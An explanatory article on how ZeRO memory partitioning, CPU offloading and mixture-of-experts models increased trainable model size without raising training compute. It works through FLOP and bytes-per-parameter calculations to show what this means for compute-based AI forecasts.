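# How memory offloading and sparse expert layers raised the size of trainable models, and what that implies for compute-based forecasts of AI scale

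## Model size, training compute and forecasts

Engineers usually measure a neural network's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Since 2019 they have found ways to train networks with far more parameters on the same GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). Some of these methods split the contents of memory across the GPUs, or move part of them to a computer's ordinary memory and disk. Another changes the network so that each piece of text passes through only a small part of it. People who forecast AI progress often reason from the amount of computation used in training, so with each such advance they have to decide whether a larger trainable model changes the forecast, and by how much.

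An early example of offloading is DeepSpeed's *10x bigger model training on a single GPU with ZeRO-Offload*, a September 2020 announcement from Microsoft's library for training large models. It put the largest model that a machine with one GPU could train at 13 billion parameters, ten times the earlier limit. The paper behind the announcement, *ZeRO-Offload* by Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, measured that increase against PyTorch, a widely used training framework. The GPU still performed the same number of calculations per second, so a forecaster who treats the result as a tenfold increase in scale will predict milestones years too early.

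### One training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict the next one. Most of its parameters are numbers in large grids called matrices. The model processes a token by multiplying a list of numbers by one matrix after another. A dense model uses all of its matrices for every token.

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of tokens and predicts what follows each one, and the loss measures how far the predictions fall from the actual text. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer then uses a fixed rule to turn the gradients into new parameter values. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports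 that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with a rule called Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, so the computer has to store more than the current step's gradients.

### Memory and arithmetic speed

A GPU's memory and its speed can limit a training run in different ways. During training, the memory has to hold the model state, which consists of each parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. The model state takes several times as much room as the parameters alone, and if it does not fit, the software stops with an out-of-memory error. Lohn and Musser (2022) report in *AI and Compute* that by 2021 developers had worked around this limit by spreading a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model of 530 billion parameters, across 280 GPUs.

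A training job that needs more computation can still run on the same GPUs, but it takes longer. Each GPU has a peak number of floating-point operations per second (one operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication). It rarely gets near that peak because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs. Utilization is the share of the peak that becomes useful model computation. DeepSpeed (2021) reported 49 trillion operations per second on each of 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs with a trillion-parameter model. The V100's peak for this kind of arithmetic is about 125 trillion, so utilization was roughly 39%.

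More memory, or more efficient use of it, allows larger models to fit. It does not raise the peak rate of computation, and offloading can lower the rate achieved because data must move between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

### Counting training compute

To know how long a run will take, one needs the total amount of arithmetic, and this follows almost directly from the size of the matrices. When a token meets a matrix with n parameters, each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition, or 2n operations in all. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out what the backward pass adds: 2n operations for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs, and another 2n for the gradient with respect to the parameters themselves. That makes 6n operations per token, hence the standard formula:

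**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Active parameters are those that take part in processing one token. In a dense model that means all of them. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Brown and colleagues use the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and arrive at 3.14 × 10^23 operations. A machine performing 10^15 useful operations per second would need about ten years to complete them.

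The formula leaves out part of the attention operation, in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. This part has no parameters of its own, and its compute grows with the length of the passage. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) estimates that it adds a fraction s/6h to the compute for a layer, where s is the length of the passage in tokens and h is the width of the model. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is just under 3%. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models, which is 12% above the formula for the smallest model and 20% above it for the largest. An error of that size matters little in a forecast whose other inputs may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

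Some runs also do arithmetic that the formula excludes by design. Narayanan and colleagues saved memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Their GPUs therefore performed about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The recomputation added nothing to what the model learned, so it counts as part of the overhead that lowers utilization.

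The formula also shows the practical limits of the single-GPU record of 2020. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had 12.85 billion parameters, close to that record, and took 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Offloading made it possible to start such a run on one V100, but at 49 trillion operations per second it would take about fifteen years to finish. Offloading did make shorter jobs feasible, such as adapting an existing model to a new task with a modest amount of text. This is a real gain for the people who do them, but it has little bearing on how much training the best models receive.

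### How a compute-based forecast works

Forecasters favour compute because they can measure it, and because more of it has reliably produced better models. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* goes as far as to call the availability of useful compute the most important factor in AI progress. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) The usual forecast multiplies four quantities:

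**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar at peak speed × utilization × efficiency gains**

Spending here means the money that goes into one training run. A company's total compute bill, which also covers experiments and serving customers, is far larger. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill, including infrastructure, at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

The number of operations a budget buys depends on the price of computing and how fully the chips are used. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of training GPT-3 from the rental price of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for AI. At peak speed, the chip delivered 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP for about $450, which put the cost at roughly $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was more likely, because the lower estimate assumed low prices and perfect utilization.

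Efficiency gains include anything that lets a model reach the same result with less training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and matching that model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gain is the second number divided by the first, or about 3. For a forecaster, this is as good as having more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same comparison, treating a fixed stock of hardware with better algorithms as comparable to a larger stock without them.

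Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, from 2023, assumed that the largest training run of that year cost $61 million and that each dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP. The second figure is in line with what GPUs achieved in real training runs, so it already accounts for utilization. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of physical compute. For efficiency gains, the model started from the historical rate in computer vision, a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the same spending on the same chips one year later would count as 6 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

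The last step relates effective compute to capability, and forecasters have much less evidence for it. With its default settings, Epoch AI found a 57% chance that effective compute would reach the level at which AI transforms the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2030. This threshold depends on how much text a judge must read before reliably telling the model's work from an expert's. That number came from an internal poll, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, so the 57% is no more reliable than a guess whose range spans a factor of about 100.

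Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the threshold with a curve. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. They write it as Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is accumulated efficiency gains, and F is an unknown function that they argue is a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The forecast therefore depends heavily on compute growth. When they replaced the historical trend with OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows around 2028, the forecast date for one-month tasks moved from 2029 to 2033.

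As a check, Whitfill and colleagues took two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share training methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families. Two families are limited evidence, and the line flattened at the highest levels of compute. It probably flattened because Meta had trained its Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, so the largest got far fewer tokens per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, the figure rose to 95%. Adding parameters without matching data raised capability less than the compute used would suggest.

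Other forecasters use pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, to link compute to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn much of what makes them useful for science and programming. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured the 13 models in its published series on material from its own codebase.

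Parameter count is not one of the four factors in the product, but a memory-saving method can still affect those factors indirectly. Epoch AI, for example, listed memory optimization among the changes that might let future chips deliver more computation for the same money. A method can alter the forecast this way only if it makes the computation cheaper or faster, and fitting a bigger model in memory does not by itself do that.

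### Three quantities called "scale"

A model's scale can mean its total parameters, its active parameters or its training compute. For years this ambiguity did little harm, because the total and active counts are equal in a dense model, and compute rises in proportion to them if the amount of training text is fixed. All eight versions of GPT-3 were trained on 300 billion tokens, and the largest has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 1,400 times the compute to train. Lohn and Musser could therefore define a future GPT-4 by size alone, as a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters, and calculate its training cost from that.

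Model size alone has never determined training compute, because developers choose the number of training tokens separately. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, language models from 2018 and 2019, both have 355 million parameters. Brown and colleagues estimate that RoBERTa-Large trained on eight times as many tokens and so used eight times the compute. Their table also lists the share of parameters active for each token, which is one half for T5, a Google model that reads its input with one half of the network and writes its output with the other.

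That share is much lower in mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Total parameters can therefore grow while active parameters stay constant. Lohn and Musser noted that by the start of 2022, Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had each released such a model with over a trillion parameters.

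A laboratory that reports a model "ten times larger" on the same GPUs may thus mean quite different things. With GPT-3 as the starting point, they look like this:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Ten times larger, dense, same data | 1.75 trillion | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^24 |
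| Ten times larger, dense, same compute | 1.75 trillion | 1.75 trillion | 30 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Ten times larger, mixture-of-experts, same data | 1.75 trillion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 |

Training the dense model on the same data would take ten times as long on the same GPUs, if utilization stayed the same, and finishing sooner would require more hardware. If compute were held fixed, the dense model could train on only a tenth of the text, and under the scaling law in Epoch AI's forecast it would have a higher loss than GPT-3. The mixture-of-experts model needs about as much arithmetic as GPT-3 did. If it performs better, the improvement is an efficiency gain, which has to be measured by experiment because it can't be calculated from the parameter count.

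Outsiders who try to infer a model's size from its training compute find the same loose relationship between the two. In December 2026 the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew attention to Anthropic's disclosure that most of its Claude models of that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about one generation of Claude Opus. He had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which by the formula comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His revised guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. His compute estimate fell by a factor of four but his size estimate fell by less than a third, because he attributed most of the difference to training data.

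## Calculating training memory and dividing it among GPUs

Training memory depends on a model's total parameter count, including parameters that a given token does not use, because a parameter must be stored to be updated. To check whether a model fits on a cluster, an engineer multiplies that count by the bytes needed per parameter, then works out how much of the result each GPU must hold.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

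The usual figure is 16 bytes. It comes from mixed-precision training, in which the GPU does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers because it processes them much faster than 32-bit ones. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes 4. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, give this count for the Adam optimizer:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit form, which the forward and backward passes use
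- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 12 bytes for the optimizer state: a 32-bit copy of the parameter, a running average of the gradient and a running average of the squared gradient, at 4 bytes each

Training keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the parameter because a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits. A single training step often changes a parameter by less than a thousandth of its value, and rounding to 16 bits would erase the change. The optimizer therefore updates the 32-bit copy and rounds it to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

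For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the 16-bit parameters alone take 3 GB. The full model state takes 24 GB.

### The three stages of ZeRO

The simplest way to train on many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model state and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. Because each GPU still stores all 16 bytes per parameter, adding GPUs shortens the run but doesn't make room for a larger model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a GPU with 32 GB could hold at most 2 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that training ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion.

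The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) removes the duplicates in three stages, each building on the one before. Its communication can be compared with that of ordinary data parallelism, in which GPUs average gradients in two operations. First, each GPU collects and adds up every GPU's gradients for one share of the parameters. The GPUs then pass the finished shares around until all of them have the full set. Each operation moves about one number per parameter in and out of every GPU, so ordinary data parallelism moves about two numbers per parameter in each training step.

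**Stage 1 divides the optimizer state.** With 64 GPUs, each one still stores all the parameters and gradients in 16-bit form, but only a 64th of the optimizer state, which takes up 12 bytes per parameter. After the backward pass, each GPU updates only the parameters whose optimizer state it holds. The GPUs then exchange the updated parameters so that each has the whole model for the next step.

**Stage 2 also divides the gradients.** Once the backward pass has produced the gradients for a group of parameters, the GPUs send them to the one GPU that updates that group. That GPU adds them up, and the others free the memory that held them. The GPUs still exchange a total of two numbers per parameter, one for the gradient and one for the updated parameter.

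**Stage 3 also divides the parameters**, so no GPU stores the whole model. Just before the forward pass reaches a layer, the GPUs that hold its parameters send them to all the others, which discard them after use. The GPUs send the parameters again for the backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse order. Together with the gradients, this brings communication to three numbers per parameter instead of two, an increase of 50%.

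The paper's main example is a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. Stage 1 leaves 4 bytes per parameter undivided, which is 30 GB, and each GPU's share of the optimizer state adds 12 × 7.5 / 64 = 1.4 GB. The other rows follow in the same way, with N as the number of GPUs:

| Method | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 7.5 billion parameters, 1,024 GPUs | Numbers moved per parameter per step |
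|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16 | 120 GB | 120 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 30.1 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 15.1 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 0.12 GB | 3 |

Going from 64 to 1,024 GPUs hardly changes the figures for stages 1 and 2, because the 4 or 2 bytes per parameter that they leave undivided already make up nearly all of the memory used on each GPU. Stage 1 can therefore cut memory by at most a factor of four and stage 2 by at most a factor of eight, while stage 3 has no such limit.

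A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each, needs 16 TB of memory. On 1,024 GPUs, stage 2 would still put about 2 TB on each, far more than any GPU holds. Stage 3 reduces this to 15.6 GB, which fits on a 32 GB V100. Rajbhandari and colleagues concluded that a 2019 cluster could hold a trillion-parameter model, though they expected a full training run to take over a year.

### Activations and other memory

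Besides the 16 bytes per parameter of model state, the GPU holds activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs to compute gradients. Their size depends on both the model and the amount of text in the batch. For models like GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the number of stored values as 12 × width × layers × passages × tokens per passage. GPT-2 has a width of 1,600 and 48 layers. With 32 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 30 billion values. At 2 bytes each, they take up 60 GB, two and a half times as much as the model state.

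Recomputation, which Narayanan and colleagues used, greatly reduces activation memory. If the GPU saves only some of the activations, such as the input to each layer, and recomputes the rest, activation memory in the GPT-2 example falls from 60 GB to about 8 GB, but the GPU does roughly 33% more arithmetic. The saving is much larger at a trillion parameters. According to Microsoft's September 2020 announcement, the activations for a single passage take over 1 TB without recomputation and about 20 GB with it.

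Training software also needs working space. It often copies all the gradients into one array of 32-bit numbers before sending them, because networks handle large messages more efficiently. For 1.5 billion parameters, that array takes 6 GB. Together with 24 GB of model state and 8 GB of activations, GPT-2 would need 38 GB, which is consistent with its failure to train on a 32 GB GPU. Free memory can also be split into pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

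The 16-byte count, which ignores all this, overestimated the maximum model size by about a fifth in two cases. For stage 1 on 64 GPUs, it gives a maximum of 7.6 billion parameters, but the largest model that ran had 6.2 billion. On 1,024 GPUs, with the model divided further, it gives 121.6 billion, but the largest that ran had 100 billion. The count is accurate enough for most purposes, but a run with long passages or large batches needs a separate estimate for activations.

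### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

ZeRO was not the first way to divide a model, and large runs have nearly always combined it with two others.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among the GPUs. Each GPU multiplies by its own slice, and the GPUs combine their results before the calculation continues. This divides the model state and some of the activations within each layer. But the GPUs have to exchange data several times per layer, which works well only over fast connections. Rajbhandari and colleagues used servers with 16 GPUs, where each link carried 300 GB per second within a server but only 12.5 GB per second between servers. When they used Nvidia's Megatron-LM software to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, each GPU performed only about 5 trillion operations per second, less than 5% of its peak.

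Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. Each GPU runs its block and passes the activations to the GPU that holds the next one. This takes little communication, so it works between servers. However, the later GPUs sit idle at the start of a step until the first results reach them. They sit idle again at the end, because the backward pass runs from the last block to the first, so the GPUs with the earliest layers finish last. Engineers shorten these gaps by splitting the batch into many small parts, called micro-batches, and sending them through one after another. Microsoft reported 81% efficiency with four times as many micro-batches as pipeline stages, and 90% with eight times as many.

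Tensor and pipeline parallelism account for some of the gains that people associate with ZeRO. In September 2020, Microsoft showed that its DeepSpeed library could train a trillion-parameter model on 800 V100s. The software cut each matrix into 16 slices and divided the layers into 50 pipeline stages, so the 800 GPUs together held exactly one copy of the model. ZeRO removes duplicates between copies, so it saved no memory here. Each GPU held 1.25 billion parameters, or 20 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

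In that announcement, ZeRO helped make training faster. Microsoft tested ways to train a model of about GPT-3's size on the same 800 GPUs. Tensor and pipeline parallelism alone could train it, but they split the work into pieces too small to use the GPUs efficiently. Pipeline and data parallelism without tensor parallelism ran out of memory. Combining all three worked best, reaching 49 trillion operations per second on each GPU, with ZeRO stage 1 dividing the optimizer state among the copies of the model.

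### ZeRO on 400 GPUs

The ZeRO paper's experiments also relied on tensor parallelism for the largest models. Rajbhandari and colleagues had not yet built stage 3, so they tested stage 2, along with several methods for reducing the memory used by activations and buffers, on up to 400 V100s. Their largest model had 170 billion parameters, which they called more than eight times the previous state of the art. That comparison assumes Megatron-LM could train at most 16 to 20 billion parameters at an acceptable speed. Elsewhere the paper puts Megatron-LM's limit for efficient training at 40 billion, which makes the gain slightly more than four times.

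The 170-billion-parameter run used 16-way tensor parallelism, so each GPU was responsible for 10.6 billion parameters, which would have taken 170 GB at 16 bytes each. The 400 GPUs held 25 copies of the model, and ZeRO stage 2 reduced the requirement to (2 + 14/25) × 10.6 = 27 GB per GPU, just within the 32 GB available. Tensor parallelism thus cut the memory per GPU by a factor of 16, and ZeRO cut it by a further factor of about six. The run still fitted only because the software moved stored activations to CPU memory.

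With ZeRO, each GPU sustained over 38 trillion operations per second on a model of 100 billion parameters, about 30% of its peak. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported speeds up to ten times those of Megatron-LM alone. Much of the speedup came from avoiding the slow links between servers. To fit the same model, Megatron-LM had to split it into 128 slices across eight servers, while ZeRO needed only 16 slices within one server. Rajbhandari and colleagues did not test pipeline parallelism, which avoids the same bottleneck, so the tenfold figure overstates ZeRO's advantage over the best alternative.

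Saving memory did make training faster, though. When the number of GPUs training a 60-billion-parameter model rose from 64 to 400, total speed rose by a larger factor. Each GPU had less model state to store, so each copy of the model could process 64 passages at a time instead of 16, and GPUs work more efficiently on larger batches. In the forecasting formula, this is an increase in utilization. The gain is limited by how far below peak speed the GPUs started, and it is much smaller than the increase in model size.

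ZeRO also helped people who did not want to rewrite their models for tensor parallelism. With data parallelism alone on 128 GPUs, it raised the largest trainable model from 1.4 billion to 13 billion parameters. Each GPU also ran more than twice as fast.

Microsoft used ZeRO to train Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters that was the largest published at the time. According to Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, the team combined stage 1 with Megatron-LM, though the ZeRO paper credits the larger package that includes stage 2. Dividing the optimizer state let them use a quarter as many tensor slices and a batch four times as large, which tripled the speed. They could train with batches of 512 passages on 256 GPUs, while Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024 GPUs. The finished model predicted text better than the previous record holder, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.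 Turing-NLG is good evidence that ZeRO worked in a complete training run, but it was a tenth the size of the largest model in the ZeRO paper's speed tests.

### Memory in current training runs

Large runs today often use the first stage of ZeRO and leave most of the dividing to other methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs. DeepSeek split the model's layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and used expert parallelism to spread each layer's experts across 64 GPUs. It saved enough memory elsewhere to do without tensor parallelism. One full set of experts occupied 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs, so the cluster held only two copies of each expert, and most of the model state was already divided among 1,024 GPUs before ZeRO was applied.

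*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a model with 1.04 trillion total parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training used 16 pipeline stages, 16-way expert parallelism and ZeRO stage 1. Moonshot kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Kimi K2.5*. ZeRO stage 3 would suit such runs poorly because a pipeline sends many micro-batches through every layer in each step, and the GPUs would have to fetch the parameters again for each micro-batch.

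The number of bytes per parameter has changed too. DeepSeek stored Adam's two running averages in BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but fewer digits. This saved 4 bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek saw no loss in performance. But it kept gradients in 32 bits because it added up many small contributions before each update. The gradients therefore took 2 bytes more per parameter than in the ZeRO count.

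Moonshot saved 4 bytes per parameter in another way, by replacing Adam with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average for each parameter instead of two. The memory layout that Applied Compute, an AI company, published for training Kimi K3 follows DeepSeek's pattern but keeps everything except the 16-bit parameters in CPU memory. The table below compares these layouts in bytes per parameter. The Kimi K2 row assumes that Moonshot stores its optimizer state in 32 bits, as is usual.

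| Layout | Parameter | Gradient | 32-bit copy | Running averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO paper, Adam | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Adam | 1–2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13–14 |
| Kimi K2, Muon | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Applied Compute for Kimi K3, Adam | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The total per parameter has changed little since 2019, so 16 bytes remains a reasonable first estimate. DeepSeek's actual figure is somewhat higher than the table shows because its pipeline schedule needs a second copy of the parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026), which require about 39 TB at 14 bytes each.

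Kimi K2, a recent example, needs 6 bytes per parameter for its parameters and gradients, or about 6 TB in total. Moonshot spread them over groups of 256 GPUs, or 24 GB per GPU. The optimizer state takes another 8 bytes per parameter, or about 8 TB. On a large cluster, ZeRO divides this among so many GPUs that each holds very little. On a cluster of only 256, it would add 32 GB to each GPU, so Moonshot could move some of it to CPU memory. In either case, the model state took about 30 GB of the 80 GB on each GPU.

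The remaining 50 GB was too small for the activations. Moonshot recomputed those that took little computation to produce, stored some of the others in 8 bits and moved the rest to CPU memory. DeepSeek also recomputed only operations that took little computation, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that lets engineers choose individual results to recompute. Selective recomputation adds much less computation than the older method, which adds 33%.

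### Dividing memory with the Muon optimizer

Muon makes ZeRO harder to use. Adam updates each parameter separately, so a matrix can be split between GPUs. Muon can't correctly update the pieces separately, because it uses a series of matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iterations, to bring the running average of the whole matrix's gradients close to an orthogonal matrix.

Developers have found two main solutions. One is to keep each matrix whole and give different matrices to different GPUs. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, and spread the matrices so that each GPU had a similar load. The shares can't be exactly equal, which leaves some space empty, but this usually added less than 10% to the memory required. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar system that balances the amount of arithmetic instead.

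The other solution is to leave the matrices split and reassemble them when needed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a run that used PyTorch's version of ZeRO stage 3. For each matrix, one GPU collected the pieces of the running average, did the calculation and sent the results back. Processing some matrices while others were in transit roughly halved the optimizer's running time. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a similar overlap, and its developers also moved Muon's running averages to CPU memory between steps.

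With enough engineering, the extra time can be small. *DMuon* (2026) reports training steps within 2% of their time with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. *Dion3* (2026) suggests that such results may not apply widely. It attributes Moonshot's success partly to favourable circumstances: Kimi's matrices are small for a model of its size, pipeline and expert parallelism already spread them across GPUs, and older versions of the training software happened to keep most matrices whole, which newer versions no longer do.

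Developers accept this trouble mainly because models trained with Muon learn more from each token, and the memory it saves is a side benefit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the training compute. If that holds for the largest runs, Muon roughly doubles effective compute. The 4 bytes it saves per parameter only reduce the number of GPUs needed to hold the model.

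## Adding CPU memory and disk

Dividing the model state among GPUs helps only those who have many of them. Others have to use the machine's CPU memory or disk. Nvidia's DGX-2, a server with 16 V100s, has 0.5 TB of GPU memory, 1.5 TB of CPU memory and 28 TB of solid-state disk. CPU memory and disk are also cheaper. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the price per gigabyte at about $20 for GPU memory, $5 to $12 for CPU memory and about 10 cents for disk.

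Offloading can slow training because a V100 reads its own memory at 600 to 900 GB per second but exchanges data with the CPU at only about 12 GB per second. Offloading therefore works well only if each training step moves little data between the GPU and the CPU.

### How ZeRO-Offload splits the work

Ren and colleagues chose what to move to the CPU by comparing how much arithmetic each part of a training step needs. In the forward and backward passes, the number of operations grows with both the parameter count and the number of tokens in the batch. The optimizer does only a few operations per parameter, regardless of batch size. Because a CPU is far slower than a GPU, ZeRO-Offload runs both passes on the GPU and only the optimizer update on the CPU.

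The GPU keeps only the 16-bit parameters. During the backward pass it sends each gradient to CPU memory soon after computing it, then frees the space. The CPU holds the optimizer state. Once it has all the gradients, it updates the parameters and sends the new 16-bit values back to the GPU for the next step.

For each parameter, the GPU sends 2 bytes of gradient to the CPU and receives 2 bytes of updated parameter, a total of 4 bytes per step. If the GPU did the update instead, the 12 bytes of optimizer state would have to cross the link in both directions. Ren and colleagues showed that no split that moves whole parts of the model state can transfer less than 4 bytes per parameter. Training is a loop in which parameters produce gradients and gradients produce new parameters, so dividing it between two processors cuts it in at least two places, and at least 2 bytes per parameter cross at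 each cut. Keeping the 16-bit parameters in CPU memory as well would raise the total to 6 bytes, because the GPU needs them in both the forward and backward passes.

This leaves 2 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter on the GPU. A model of 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB of a V100's 32 GB, with another 182 GB in CPU memory. This was the largest model Ren and colleagues could train on one V100, compared with 1.4 billion parameters in PyTorch without offloading. The GPU also ran faster, at 40 trillion operations per second with a 10-billion-parameter model, while PyTorch reached 30 trillion with its 1.4-billion-parameter model. An earlier system, L2L, could fit 17 billion parameters on the same GPU by also moving the parameters in and out of its memory. But it moved 28 bytes per parameter in each step, and ZeRO-Offload was 14% faster on average.

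### Transfer time and batch size

Whether the link slows training down depends on how long the GPU spends computing in each step. Take a 10-billion-parameter model on one V100. At 4 bytes per parameter, 40 GB cross the link, which takes 3.3 seconds at 12 GB per second. With recomputation of activations, the GPU does 8 operations per parameter per token. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, measured about 70 trillion operations per second on a V100 when slow transfers did not hold it up. At that speed, one passage of 1,024 tokens takes

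8 × 10^10 × 1,024 / (70 × 10^12) = 1.2 seconds.

With so small a batch, the transfer takes nearly three times as long as the computation. Larger batches reverse this:

| Passages per step | Tokens | Computation | Transfer | Transfer ÷ computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.2 s | 3.3 s | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 3.5 s | 3.3 s | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 11.7 s | 3.3 s | 0.28 |
| 32 | 32,768 | 37.4 s | 3.3 s | 0.09 |

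In general, with P parameters, T tokens per step, a link speed of b bytes per second and a GPU speed of s operations per second,

**transfer time ÷ computation time = (4P / b) ÷ (8PT / s) = s / (2bT)**

The number of parameters cancels out, so on this hardware the two times are equal at about 2,900 tokens for a model of any size. Model size still matters indirectly, because a bigger model leaves less GPU memory for activations, so the batch has to shrink. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the GPU could process 32 passages at a time with models of up to 4 billion parameters, but only 4 with a model of 13 billion.

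Even a short transfer delays training if the GPU has nothing to do in the meantime. The gradients move to the CPU during the backward pass, so their transfer adds no time if the pass is long enough. But the new parameters cannot return until the CPU has calculated them. Ren and colleagues wrote a fast version of Adam for the CPU that updated 10 billion parameters in 2.6 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for PyTorch's CPU version and 1.0 second on the GPU. Returning the parameters takes another 1.7 seconds, so the GPU could wait more than 4 seconds after every 11.7 seconds of work on 10 passages.

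One remedy is to add up the gradients from many small batches before each update. In their speed tests, Ren and colleagues updated the parameters once every 512 passages. Processing that many passages takes at least ten minutes for a 10-billion-parameter model, so a 4-second wait hardly matters. The speed of 40 trillion operations per second is therefore a favourable case, and a job that needs frequent updates on small batches would run more slowly.

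### The one-step delayed update

For such jobs, Ren and colleagues offered a second remedy. While the CPU applies the gradients from one step, the GPU starts the next step with the parameters it already has instead of waiting. Each set of gradients therefore comes from parameters that are one update out of date. They switched this on only after the first 40 steps, because gradients change quickly at the start of training. With 8 passages at a time, the overlap made training 1.12 to 1.59 times as fast.

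Out-of-date parameters could make a model learn less well. In a GPT-2 run of 100,000 steps, the loss was slightly worse than in ordinary training between steps 2,000 and 5,000, then matched it. A BERT-Large model fine-tuned to answer questions reached the same final score with or without the delayed update. Two small models are limited evidence. According to Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2025), in *MLP-Offload*, DeepSpeed later dropped the delayed update because of inconsistencies in the models.

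### Offloading on several GPUs

ZeRO-Offload also works with the second stage of ZeRO, so each GPU sends only its own share of the gradients to the CPU. Combined with tensor parallelism, it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on the 16 GPUs of a DGX-2, where Megatron-LM alone ran out of memory above 15 billion.

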